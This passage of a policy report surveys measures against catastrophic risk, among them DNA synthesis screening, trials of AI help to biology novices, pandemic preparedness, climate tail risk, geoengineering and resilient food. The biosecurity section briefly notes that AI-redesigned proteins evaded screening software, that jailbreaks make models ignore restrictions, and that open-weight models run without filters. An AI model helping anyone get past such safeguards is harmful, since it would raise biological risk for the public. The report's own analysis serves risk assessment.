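Europe has no binding rules in force either. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments must approve. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories. That gives them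 a reason to screen American orders, though not necessarily anyone else's. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes adding screening to the AI talks between the American and Chinese governments.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that Sentinel Bio, a funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 90% of the suppliers that screen would catch a dangerous order, somebody who chose a supplier at random would fail to obtain one about 72% of the time. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers are lax, because a terrorist would not choose at random.

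Screening software also needs constant updates, because AI can produce sequences that are not closely similar to any in the databases. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past the software in computer tests. They did not show that the designs would have been dangerous, and the screening companies had released fixes before the paper appeared.

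### What experts expect AI to add

Somebody who obtains DNA still needs to know what to do with it, and AI models might supply that knowledge if their safeguards fail. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is the largest study of how much these precautions might matter. It collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work.

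Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for a series of imagined situations. The table shows the experts' medians, with a last column that works out the risk over ten years if the annual figure stayed the same:

| Situation | Risk in 2028 | Risk over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
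| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory screening | 0.4% | 4% |

The safeguards in the last row are keeping model weights private and protecting against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Screening means that suppliers in major economies are legally required to check orders and customers. Together these measures remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The experts evidently thought that stopping people when they place an order or ask AI for help would work even if AI became very good at teaching them. But their estimates assume that the safeguards work and that governments enforce the laws, which isn't the case everywhere. Anyone can download an open-weight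 model and run it without its maker's filters.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The researchers then ran the test with OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply an annual risk of 1.5%, but whether to take them literally depends on how well a written test predicts what people can do in a laboratory.

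### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's researchers, notes that o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, so the AI group had ample book knowledge available.

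For eight weeks, 77 people with AI and 76 without it worked alone on five tasks that together simulated making a virus, using a harmless one. Staff judged the results without knowing which group had produced them. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' confidence in their assistants fell over time.

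*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To get more out of the data, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI most likely gave a small benefit, and a very large one is hard to reconcile with the data.

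Real attackers might do better or worse than these students. The trial was easier than a real attack because it supplied the laboratory and materials and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But the participants were beginners with eight weeks and last year's models. A later analysis of their chat transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave wrong advice. That makes the result less reassuring than it looks, because better models can give better advice, though they would change little if poor laboratory technique were the only obstacle.

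The trial surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the share of each group that would complete the core tasks:

| Forecasters | Without AI (median) | With AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
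| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. The forecasters also estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, and 65 of them did so again after seeing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters' median would change more, rising to 0.7%.

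The forecasters' modest reaction seems right. The trial is a good reason to doubt that a high score on a virology test multiplies the risk by five, as the experts had assumed in 2025, but the 0.3% baseline did not depend on AI. Repeating the trial with current models would cost very little compared with the harm a pandemic could do.

### Verifying the ban on biological weapons

A government with its own laboratories can develop biological weapons without a chatbot or a mail-order supplier. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, and almost every country has joined, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was a member when anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk, and it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history at the time.

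Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits to check compliance, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. The objection has some force. Biological weapons programmes are harder to detect than missile silos, which satellites can count, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much the same equipment and a small programme would fit inside an ordinary building.

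In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to consider verification, among other things, but by the end of 2025 it had not agreed on a system. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to verify compliance with the convention using AI, but he didn't explain how that would work. In response to the American objection, supporters of verification concede that regular declarations, visits and investigations of suspicious outbreaks wouldn't catch every cheat. They argue that these measures would still force a secret programme to be smaller and more careful, and would give honest governments a way to clear their names.

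### Detecting an outbreak early

If prevention fails, responding early matters more than almost anything else. When cases double every four days, starting two weeks sooner means facing about one-eleventh as many infections.

Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak early, because infected people often shed viruses before they feel ill enough to see a doctor. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there had become paralysed, and health officials offered a booster to every child in the city aged one to nine. Standard tests detect only the pathogens they are designed for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could detect a pathogen that nobody has seen before, including an engineered one. It costs more because laboratories have to sequence a great deal of harmless material to find a rare virus.

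The United States was spending about $125 million a year on wastewater monitoring in 2025, or less than 40 cents per person. Most of that paid for tests for known diseases. To detect new ones, health agencies would have to add routine sequencing. They would also have to decide in advance how strong a signal has to be before they act on it, because if they respond to an alarm only by requesting more data, they lose the days gained by detecting the threat early.

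### Protective equipment and cleaner air

Respirators and clean air give people time to respond because they work before anyone knows what the pathogen is. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Respirators that cut transmission by 40% would lower that number to 1.8, and the outbreak would still grow. If cleaner air halved the remaining transmission, the number would fall to 0.9 and the outbreak would shrink. Measures that are too weak on their own can therefore control an outbreak when combined, at least if they work independently.

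A well-fitted N95 respirator filters at least 95% of airborne particles, but people wear respirators badly or not at all. The best trial of masks covered about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh during COVID-19. Promoting masks raised their use from 13% to 42% and cut confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. The trial tested cloth and surgical masks, which leak far more than respirators, and most people in the villages still wore no mask. We can therefore infer little from it about how well good equipment would protect people who feared for their lives.

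Plans for an extreme pandemic need to protect the workers who keep food, water and power running. Reusable respirators are well suited to this because each one can last for months. At about $30 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Governments and large employers would have to buy them beforehand, since respirators ran short worldwide within weeks in 2020.

Cleaning indoor air can protect people without requiring their cooperation. Ventilation and filters remove germs, and ultraviolet light kills them. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers aim them away from people. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates the outer layer of dead skin, which may make them safe to use in occupied rooms. British researchers found that far-UVC reduced airborne bacteria by over 98% in a room-sized test chamber.

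It is much less clear whether germicidal ultraviolet light prevents disease. A randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet appliances in Australian care homes found no significant fall in respiratory infections in its main analysis, but a fall of about 12% in a secondary one. Residents also catch infections in places without lamps. Far-UVC also produces some ozone, which is harmful and reacts with other chemicals indoors. Lamps still cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each. Trials in schools, offices and hospitals are the obvious next step, and governments will probably have to pay for them because building owners gain little from preventing a rare pandemic.

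### Faster vaccines

The American company Moderna gave the first trial dose of its COVID-19 vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but the vaccine was not authorised until December 2020. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the year, so these are the stages to try to shorten.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, wants a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of a new threat. Developers would test prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses in advance, and factories would stay ready to switch production. CEPI put the cost of its plan for 2022–2026 at $3.5 billion. One modelling study estimated that a vaccine within 100 days, with the manufacturing to match, would have saved more than 8 million lives during COVID-19. Benefits on that scale would far outweigh the plan's cost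 even if it had only a modest chance of working. American policy has moved the other way, with the US health department cancelling 22 projects worth nearly $500 million in August 2025. The projects were on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna developed so quickly.

A fast-moving pathogen could spread around the world in well under 100 days. Vaccines protect against extinction only if enough people can avoid infection until doses are available, so people would need respirators and clean air in the meantime.

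### The Pandemic Agreement

Vaccine developers cannot start without the pathogen or its genetic sequence. Countries that share these want some of the vaccine in return, since rich countries bought up most of the early supply during COVID-19. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 partly to set terms for this exchange. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during an emergency, donating at least half of that share.

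The members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which is still unfinished. The main dispute, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, is over whether researchers should be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. Richer countries want this, but poorer ones object that nobody could then trace a vaccine back to the data behind it or make its manufacturer share the benefits. Both have a point, because requiring researchers to register slows research, and a country that expects nothing in return may withhold its samples. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should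 take part.

Countries missed their original deadline of May 2026 for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex. After another round in November they promised a text for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). No country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026. Unless those companies join voluntarily, the 20% will come from a much smaller supply.

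## What can be done about extreme climate change?

Few people doubt that climate change will do great harm, but there is disagreement about whether it could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse. The answer affects which measures are worth funding.

### Is climate change an existential risk?

The argument against climate change directly causing human extinction is that even a much hotter Earth would have habitable regions near the poles and in the mountains. Warming also takes decades, which gives people time to move and to change what they grow. On this view, climate change matters mainly as a risk factor for other existential catastrophes.

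Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, do not claim that extinction is likely. They argue that researchers have barely looked. Of 2,143 papers on health and climate change in one review, only 189 discussed extreme health effects or wider breakdowns such as famine and war. They give four reasons for concern:

- Shifts in climate played a part in the fall of earlier societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
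- Warming could trigger other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
- Food shortages, lost land and financial crises could strike many countries at once, each making the others worse.
- A hotter world might be unable to recover from a different catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

The historical argument is the weakest. Earlier societies had no global trade to make up for a failed harvest, and Kemp and colleagues themselves urge care in drawing lessons from them. The argument about recovery is stronger, but it is an argument that climate change is a risk factor, so the two camps mostly agree on it.

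Nobody knows how much climate change adds to other existential risks. Suppose that warming raises the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 by a tenth, from the superforecasters' estimate of 4% to 4.4%. If just under 2% of such catastrophes end in extinction, as their forecasts implied, warming adds about 0.008 percentage points to the risk of extinction through nuclear war. That is less than a tenth of Ord's 0.1% estimate for climate change itself, but it covers only nuclear war, and the assumed rise of a tenth is a guess.

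Cutting emissions makes sense whether people fear that climate change will cause a collapse directly or see it as a risk factor for other catastrophes. Those who fear a direct collapse should care most about the hottest outcomes, and therefore about research on abrupt changes and emergency ways to cool the planet. Those who see it as a risk factor can also reduce the danger without changing the temperature, for instance by protecting food supplies or helping hostile neighbours share water. India suspended its river-sharing treaty with Pakistan in April 2025 after a terrorist attack. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and warming will make the rivers less reliable.

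### Where the tail risk comes from

Tail risk is the small chance of an outcome far worse than the expected one. For climate change, it depends mainly on how much people emit, how strongly the climate responds, and whether warming sets off irreversible changes.

Scientists measure the response by climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air doubles. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5–4°C. As a rough rule:

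eventual warming = climate sensitivity × log₂(CO2 concentration ÷ 280)

Here 280 parts per million is the concentration before industry. Today's is about 430. The rule ignores other gases, and the full warming takes centuries to arrive, but it shows how the uncertainties multiply:

| CO2 concentration | Sensitivity 2.5°C | Sensitivity 3°C | Sensitivity 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 parts per million | 1.7°C | 2.1°C | 3.1°C |
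| 560 parts per million | 2.5°C | 3.0°C | 4.5°C |
| 700 parts per million | 3.3°C | 4.0°C | 5.9°C |

Stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations at 450 parts per million instead of 700 prevents 1.9°C of warming if climate sensitivity is 3°C, and 2.9°C if it is 4.5°C. Emission cuts therefore prevent more warming if the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive, which makes them insurance against extreme climate change.

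Kemp and colleagues put the chance of climate sensitivity above 4.5°C at 18%. That looks too high, because the IPCC's likely range covers at least two-thirds of the probability. If the rest is split evenly above and below that range, only about 17% is left for everything above 4°C.

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. One modelling study that Kemp and colleagues cite found that about 2°C of warming would commit the West Antarctic ice sheet to irreversible loss. Thawing permafrost and burning forests release carbon that adds to warming, so crossing one threshold can make crossing another more likely. Most of these changes are slow by human standards. Ice sheets, for example, take centuries or longer to melt. The slow pace makes these changes less likely to kill everyone, but no later government could undo them.

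The most alarming possibility is that the low clouds that shade the subtropical oceans could break up, adding about 8°C of warming. In simulations, this happened only when carbon dioxide reached around 1,200 parts per million, nearly three times today's level. As far as anyone knows, there is little risk of this if concentrations stay well below that.

### Where current policies lead

The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates in its *Emissions Gap Report 2026* that current policies would lead to 2.8°C by 2100, with more warming afterwards. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the other projections, which are 2.6°C if governments keep their current pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, and 2.1°C if they also meet their long-term net-zero targets.

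In earlier editions, UNEP reported the level that warming had a two-in-three chance of staying below. If its 2.8°C figure means the same thing, there is about a one-in-three chance of exceeding it. The New Indian Express' *Global temperature set to cross 2°C by mid-century* gives a 10% chance of more than 3.4°C, which it credits only to "researchers". The chance of passing 3°C, which Kemp and colleagues call extreme, would then be between 10% and 33%. That would make it far more likely than most of the catastrophes in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but 3°C of warming is also far less deadly than those catastrophes.

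The world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming, the more ambitious limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement. On UNEP's best remaining path, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but national pledges would cut them by 11–15%. In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2, about the same as in 2024.

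Warming projections have fallen since 2015, when they were 3–3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. They rose in 2026, which Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to UNEP's report, blames mainly on policy reversals in the United States. He also warns against taking comfort from the smaller gap between pledges and the 1.5°C path, because the gap shrank only when UNEP replaced an unattainable path with one that allows more warming.

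### What happened at COP31

COP31, the annual UN climate conference, was held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 and ended on 22 November, almost 50 hours late, without an overall agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) describes a final draft that accepted that warming would pass 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels. The draft did mention carbon capture, which collects CO2 from chimneys, and opponents feared that producers would use the technology to justify more drilling. The European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected.

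Accounts differ on who was to blame. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group for blocking any mention of fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, blames the EU for threatening to walk out. Turkish officials told reporters that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels before the EU raised new objections over trade, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. All three accounts come from parties to the dispute or their sympathisers.

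The collapse of the proposed pact probably changes the temperature very little. The pact would not have forced any government to cut emissions, and countries did agree on 36 other items, including rules for carbon markets and the fund that helps countries adapt. But the conference works by consensus, so a few states can block any text they dislike. Plans for avoiding 3°C should therefore not depend on all governments agreeing.

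### How the main measures affect the tail

A measure that lowers expected warming doesn't necessarily do much about the worst cases. The table compares the main options on both counts:

| Measure | Effect on the expected outcome | Effect on the tail | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon pricing and regulation | Moderate cuts where governments enforce them | Larger if the climate is very sensitive | A new government can repeal them |
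| Cheap clean technology | Large, because every country can buy it | Large, because it works even where climate policy fails | Steel, cement, aviation and farming lag behind |
| Methane cuts | Modest but fast | Slow warming quickly after a bad surprise | The gain happens only once |
| Carbon removal | Tiny so far | Can lower CO2 after an overshoot | Very expensive at the necessary scale |
| Adaptation | Less harm from each degree | Makes famine and conflict less likely | Some heat is beyond human tolerance |
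| Reflecting sunlight | Could cool the planet within a year or two | Could shrink the tail or lengthen it | Sudden warming if it stops |

Carbon pricing makes emitters pay for each tonne of CO2, through a tax or tradable permits. In 2024, Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed evaluations of 21 pricing schemes and found that at least 17 had cut emissions, mostly by 5–21%. After they corrected for journals' tendency to favour positive results, the range was 4–15%. Prices were mostly low, and the reductions fall well short of a 45% cut in ten years.

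Such progress can easily reverse. The United States, for example, has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, and its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to The Straits Times' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns*. The worst outcomes are most likely if many governments do the same, so measures that would still work in that case deserve extra weight.

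### Solar power and early public support

Cheap clean technology is the best example, because people buy it to save money. Solar panels cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and less than 40 cents in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling them for about 10 cents per watt.

The price of solar panels fell by roughly 20% each time the world's total solar capacity doubled, as manufacturers learned to waste less material and built larger factories. The early panels were expensive, and governments helped pay for them. The United States funded research and bought panels for satellites, and Japan subsidised rooftop systems in the 1990s. In 2000 Germany guaranteed the owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, many times the market price of electricity. By 2010 Germany had over 40% of the world's solar capacity, despite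 its cloudy weather.

World solar capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt in 2000 to 2,000 in 2024, which is about 11 doublings. If each doubling cuts the price of solar panels by 20%, the price should have fallen to 0.8^11, or about 9%, of its 2000 level. It fell further, partly because Chinese manufacturers built more factories than the market needed.

Early support for solar panels achieved more per dollar because the market was small. In 2000, doubling the world's capacity took 1 gigawatt of panels, which cost roughly $5 billion at about $5 per watt. Doubling it from the 2024 level would take 2,000 gigawatts, or $200 billion even at 10 cents per watt. The early buyers paid one-fortieth as much for the same proportional fall in price, and all later buyers benefited.

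Subsidies don't explain all of this, since falling prices also increase sales. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies that expanded the market caused about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. Without Germany, solar power might still have become cheap, but later. German consumers also paid heavily, through a renewable energy surcharge that reached almost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017.

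Even so, the return on Germany's support for solar power was large. Solar panels generated about 2,100 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. Generating that electricity from fossil fuels would have emitted some 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2, about twice Germany's total annual greenhouse gas emissions. If German support accounts for only half of that solar power, it reduces emissions each year by about as much as eliminating all of Germany's own emissions would.

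Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* quotes the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, as saying that solar deployment has grown seven times faster than people expected a decade ago. Solar no longer needs this kind of help in most places. The same reasoning now favours technologies that are still small and expensive, such as clean steel and cement, long-lasting energy storage and advanced geothermal power. Some of them will fail, and others may never grow as solar did, because a cement works is a large construction project, while solar panels are small and mass-produced.

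### Methane and carbon removal

Oil and gas wells, coal mines, landfills, cattle and rice fields all emit methane. Over 20 years, methane traps about 80 times as much heat as the same weight of CO2 (Lebanon24's Arabic news report, *العالم أمام 4 سنوات حاسمة.. تحذير أممي من كارثة مناخية*). Most of it breaks down within about a decade, so cutting emissions slows warming almost immediately. More than 150 countries have joined a pledge to cut methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030. Meeting that target would prevent about 0.2°C of warming by 2050. Emissions were nearly unchanged in 2025, so the pledge has not achieved much yet, but companies can fix many leaks cheaply and sell the gas they save.

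Because CO2 lasts so long in the air, bringing temperatures back down after an overshoot means removing it. UNEP's best path requires removing and permanently storing about 320 billion tonnes this century, equal to eight years of current emissions. UNEP estimates that emitting 200 billion tonnes of CO2 raises peak warming by about 0.1°C. If removing the same amount lowers the temperature by 0.1°C, that reduction would cost $20 trillion at $100 a tonne, and machines that capture CO2 from the air currently cost several times as much per tonne. Planting trees is cheaper, but a fire can release the carbon again. Removal is worth developing for use late in the century, but it is a poor reason to delay cutting emissions now.

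### Adaptation

Adaptation reduces the harm from whatever warming occurs. It includes sea walls, heatwave warnings, hardier crops and larger food reserves. Protecting the food supply probably matters most for existential risk, because export bans and political unrest can spread a famine to countries with good harvests.

The danger rises much faster than the temperature. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that the annual chance of losing more than 10% of production in the world's top four maize-growing regions is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. The estimate assumes that plant breeders make no progress on heat tolerance, so it indicates how much their work could help. But adaptation gets harder as warming increases, and some combinations of heat and humidity make outdoor work deadly.

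Poor countries need the most help and have the least money. In 2025 governments promised to triple adaptation finance by 2035, but at COP31 they could not agree on the baseline for that increase, so the amount they promised is unclear. A separate UN fund for climate damage has received requests for about $2.8 billion from 119 developing countries.

### Reflecting sunlight

If the world passed a tipping point unexpectedly, the measures described so far would take years or decades to affect the temperature. Spraying fine particles into the stratosphere could work within a year or two, by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world in the same way, by about 0.5°C for a year or so, after throwing up millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Wake Smith, who studies the practicalities, estimated in 2020 that doing this with aircraft would cost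 about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, which a single large country could afford to try.

The gravest physical risk of reflecting sunlight is termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if a programme stopped. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, while the CO2 whose warming they mask stays for centuries. If a programme had come to mask 1°C of warming over 50 years and then stopped, most of that degree could return within about a decade, several times faster than the warming people, crops and forests would otherwise have faced. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic might stop the flights that release the particles just when the survivors were least able to adapt. Kemp and colleagues therefore think that reflecting sunlight could improve the middle of the range of outcomes but make the worst ones worse.

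Andy Parker and Peter Irvine replied to this worry in 2018. They argued that governments would have some months to restart the flights before much warming returned, and that several countries could keep spare aircraft. A programme that masked only a few tenths of a degree of warming could not cause a large shock, and governments could safely phase it out over decades. This reply is convincing for strikes, sabotage and changes of government, but much less so for a catastrophe that destroys all the countries able to fly the aircraft.

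Many opponents of sunlight reflection worry more about its political effects. If people believe that a cheap remedy exists, governments and oil companies may feel less pressure to cut emissions. Christine Merk and colleagues tested this in 2016 with German volunteers, who could spend money on offsetting emissions. Those who had learned about sunlight reflection did not spend less than those who hadn't. This result is reassuring about ordinary citizens, but an experiment with volunteers can't show how an oil exporter would behave. The quarrel over carbon capture in Antalya suggests that diplomats take the risk of weaker emissions cuts seriously.

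Supporters of research reply that a government facing deadly heatwaves might start spraying even without it, with little idea of what would happen to the monsoon. Research could also show that the method is too dangerous, which would help those who want to ban it. Spraying would not reduce the CO2 that makes the oceans more acidic. It could also lead to war if a country that suffered a drought blamed whoever was spraying.

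Small, public experiments and computer modelling seem worth funding, since the results would be useful whether supporters or opponents are right. Britain's research agency ARIA has committed about £57 million to such work, far less than a mistaken decision could cost. Deployment is much harder to defend without an agreement on who controls it and how it would end.

### Actions that matter beyond a country's own emissions

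A country that produces 1% of the world's CO2 can do very little about climate change by cutting only its own emissions. It emits about 0.4 billion tonnes a year at today's rate, so stopping completely would prevent 20 billion tonnes of emissions over 50 years and, by UNEP's rule, about 0.01°C of warming. Its cuts matter more if they also make a technology cheaper or show other governments that a policy works.

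Countries can use trade rules to influence emissions abroad. Since January 2026 the EU has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, which gives foreign factories a reason to cut emissions. Rules on methane leaks from imported gas work in a similar way. Many developing countries resent the carbon charge, and Chatterjee and Kung list it among the disputes at COP31. Their complaint is reasonable, since poor exporters pay for a problem that richer countries mostly caused. The EU could respond by spending the revenue on cleaner factories in those countries.

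Cheap finance may do even more. Most of the cost of a solar farm comes before it produces any electricity, so interest rates largely determine whether it can compete with a coal plant. Investors often demand at least twice the return in poorer countries that they accept in rich ones. Rich governments can get clean power built where energy demand is growing fastest by guaranteeing the loans, and they pay only when a borrower defaults.

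## Which measures help against several threats at once?

Broad measures help against several threats. For example, a government that can feed its people without sunlight is better prepared for a nuclear winter, a giant volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. Targeted measures are aimed at one threat, as when a DNA supplier checks its customers to make a biological attack harder.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead made a similar distinction between work that aims at specific effects and work, such as improving education, that relies on ripple effects nobody can predict. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an article on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective charity, points out that a chain of causes can be broad because it has many steps or because it has many separate paths to the goal. Education has both. A food plan has several paths but few steps, so it avoids the main weakness of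 long chains.

Targeted measures usually have a clearer theory of change, which people can test. Toby Ord argues that specific technologies now create much of the danger, so targeting them should achieve more than it would have in earlier centuries. According to the EA Forum article, he also argues that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work. That ratio is a good reason not to donate to general education to reduce existential risk. It is a much weaker reason not to fund resilient food or refuges, which receive hardly any money.

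Broad measures have an advantage when forecasters have missed something, because nobody can design a targeted measure against an unknown threat. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30, the same as for engineered pandemics. Governments can still prepare for what the worst disasters have in common. *Hazards with escalation potential*, a report from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and several research groups, finds that such hazards tend to hit many systems at once and overwhelm the usual emergency response. *Democratising Risk* criticises the field of existential risk for relying on simplistic models that take one threat at a time.

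The number of threats a measure covers matters less than their size. Suppose a food plan halved the existential risk from nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics. On Ord's figures, that would remove about 0.1 percentage points of risk, as much as a 1% cut in the risk from AI. The superforecasters rate the risk from AI much lower. On their figures, halving the risk of extinction from nuclear war alone would do as much as a 9% cut in the risk from AI.

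| Measure | Where it helps most | Where it helps least |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient food | Nuclear winter, volcanic eruptions, several failed harvests at once | A hostile AI system |
| Refuges | Pandemics, nuclear winter | A hostile AI system, slow climate change |
| Risk registers and a responsible office | Any threat that officials take seriously | Threats they leave off the list |
| Peace between great powers | Nuclear war, arms races in AI and biology | Natural pandemics, volcanic eruptions |

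### Food without sunlight or industry

The world stores roughly 900 million tonnes of cereals, a little under a third of what it uses in a year. If people ate all of it and gave none to animals, it would feed everyone for about six months. But about half of it is in China, and a nuclear winter could last for years. According to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED, 2023), a non-profit research group, crops would yield 80–90% fewer calories after an all-out war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The stocks would therefore only give people time to start producing food in other ways.

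Resilient foods are those that people could still produce in large amounts after such a disaster. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) reviews the options. Many are familiar, such as moving hardy crops towards the equator, building simple greenhouses, farming seaweed, and feeding cattle and sheep on grass and crop waste. Others need factories, such as growing bacteria on natural gas and drying them into a protein powder, or using enzymes to break down wood fibre into sugar.

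Seaweed grows quickly in cool, dim water. Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that within 9 to 14 months, seaweed farms could supply the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand. Most of that would have to go to animals and fuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine for people to eat in bulk. In *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) modelled the options together for the 150-million-tonne case, with and without international trade, and included rationing and saving surplus food for the coldest years. They concluded that resilient foods and continued trade could potentially feed the whole world.

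That is a claim about what is physically possible. The model calculates the best use of the available resources, whereas governments would be improvising after a nuclear war. ALLFED's own researchers produced much of this work, so independent checks would be valuable.

Physical tests have only just begun. In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) grew staple crops in chambers that imitated the cold and dim light. Wheat, canola and potatoes produced usable harvests in the conditions expected in the tropics, but in those expected further from the equator, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The crop models behind current famine estimates do not allow for this. This cheap experiment found a mistake that years of modelling had missed, and field trials will probably find more, since a growth chamber has no pests, storms or fertiliser shortages.

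People would need vitamins and minerals as well as calories. Asal, García Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, modelled diets for poor regions and found shortfalls of calcium, iodine and vitamin B12. They suggest adding the missing nutrients to staple foods. Seaweed could supply the iodine.

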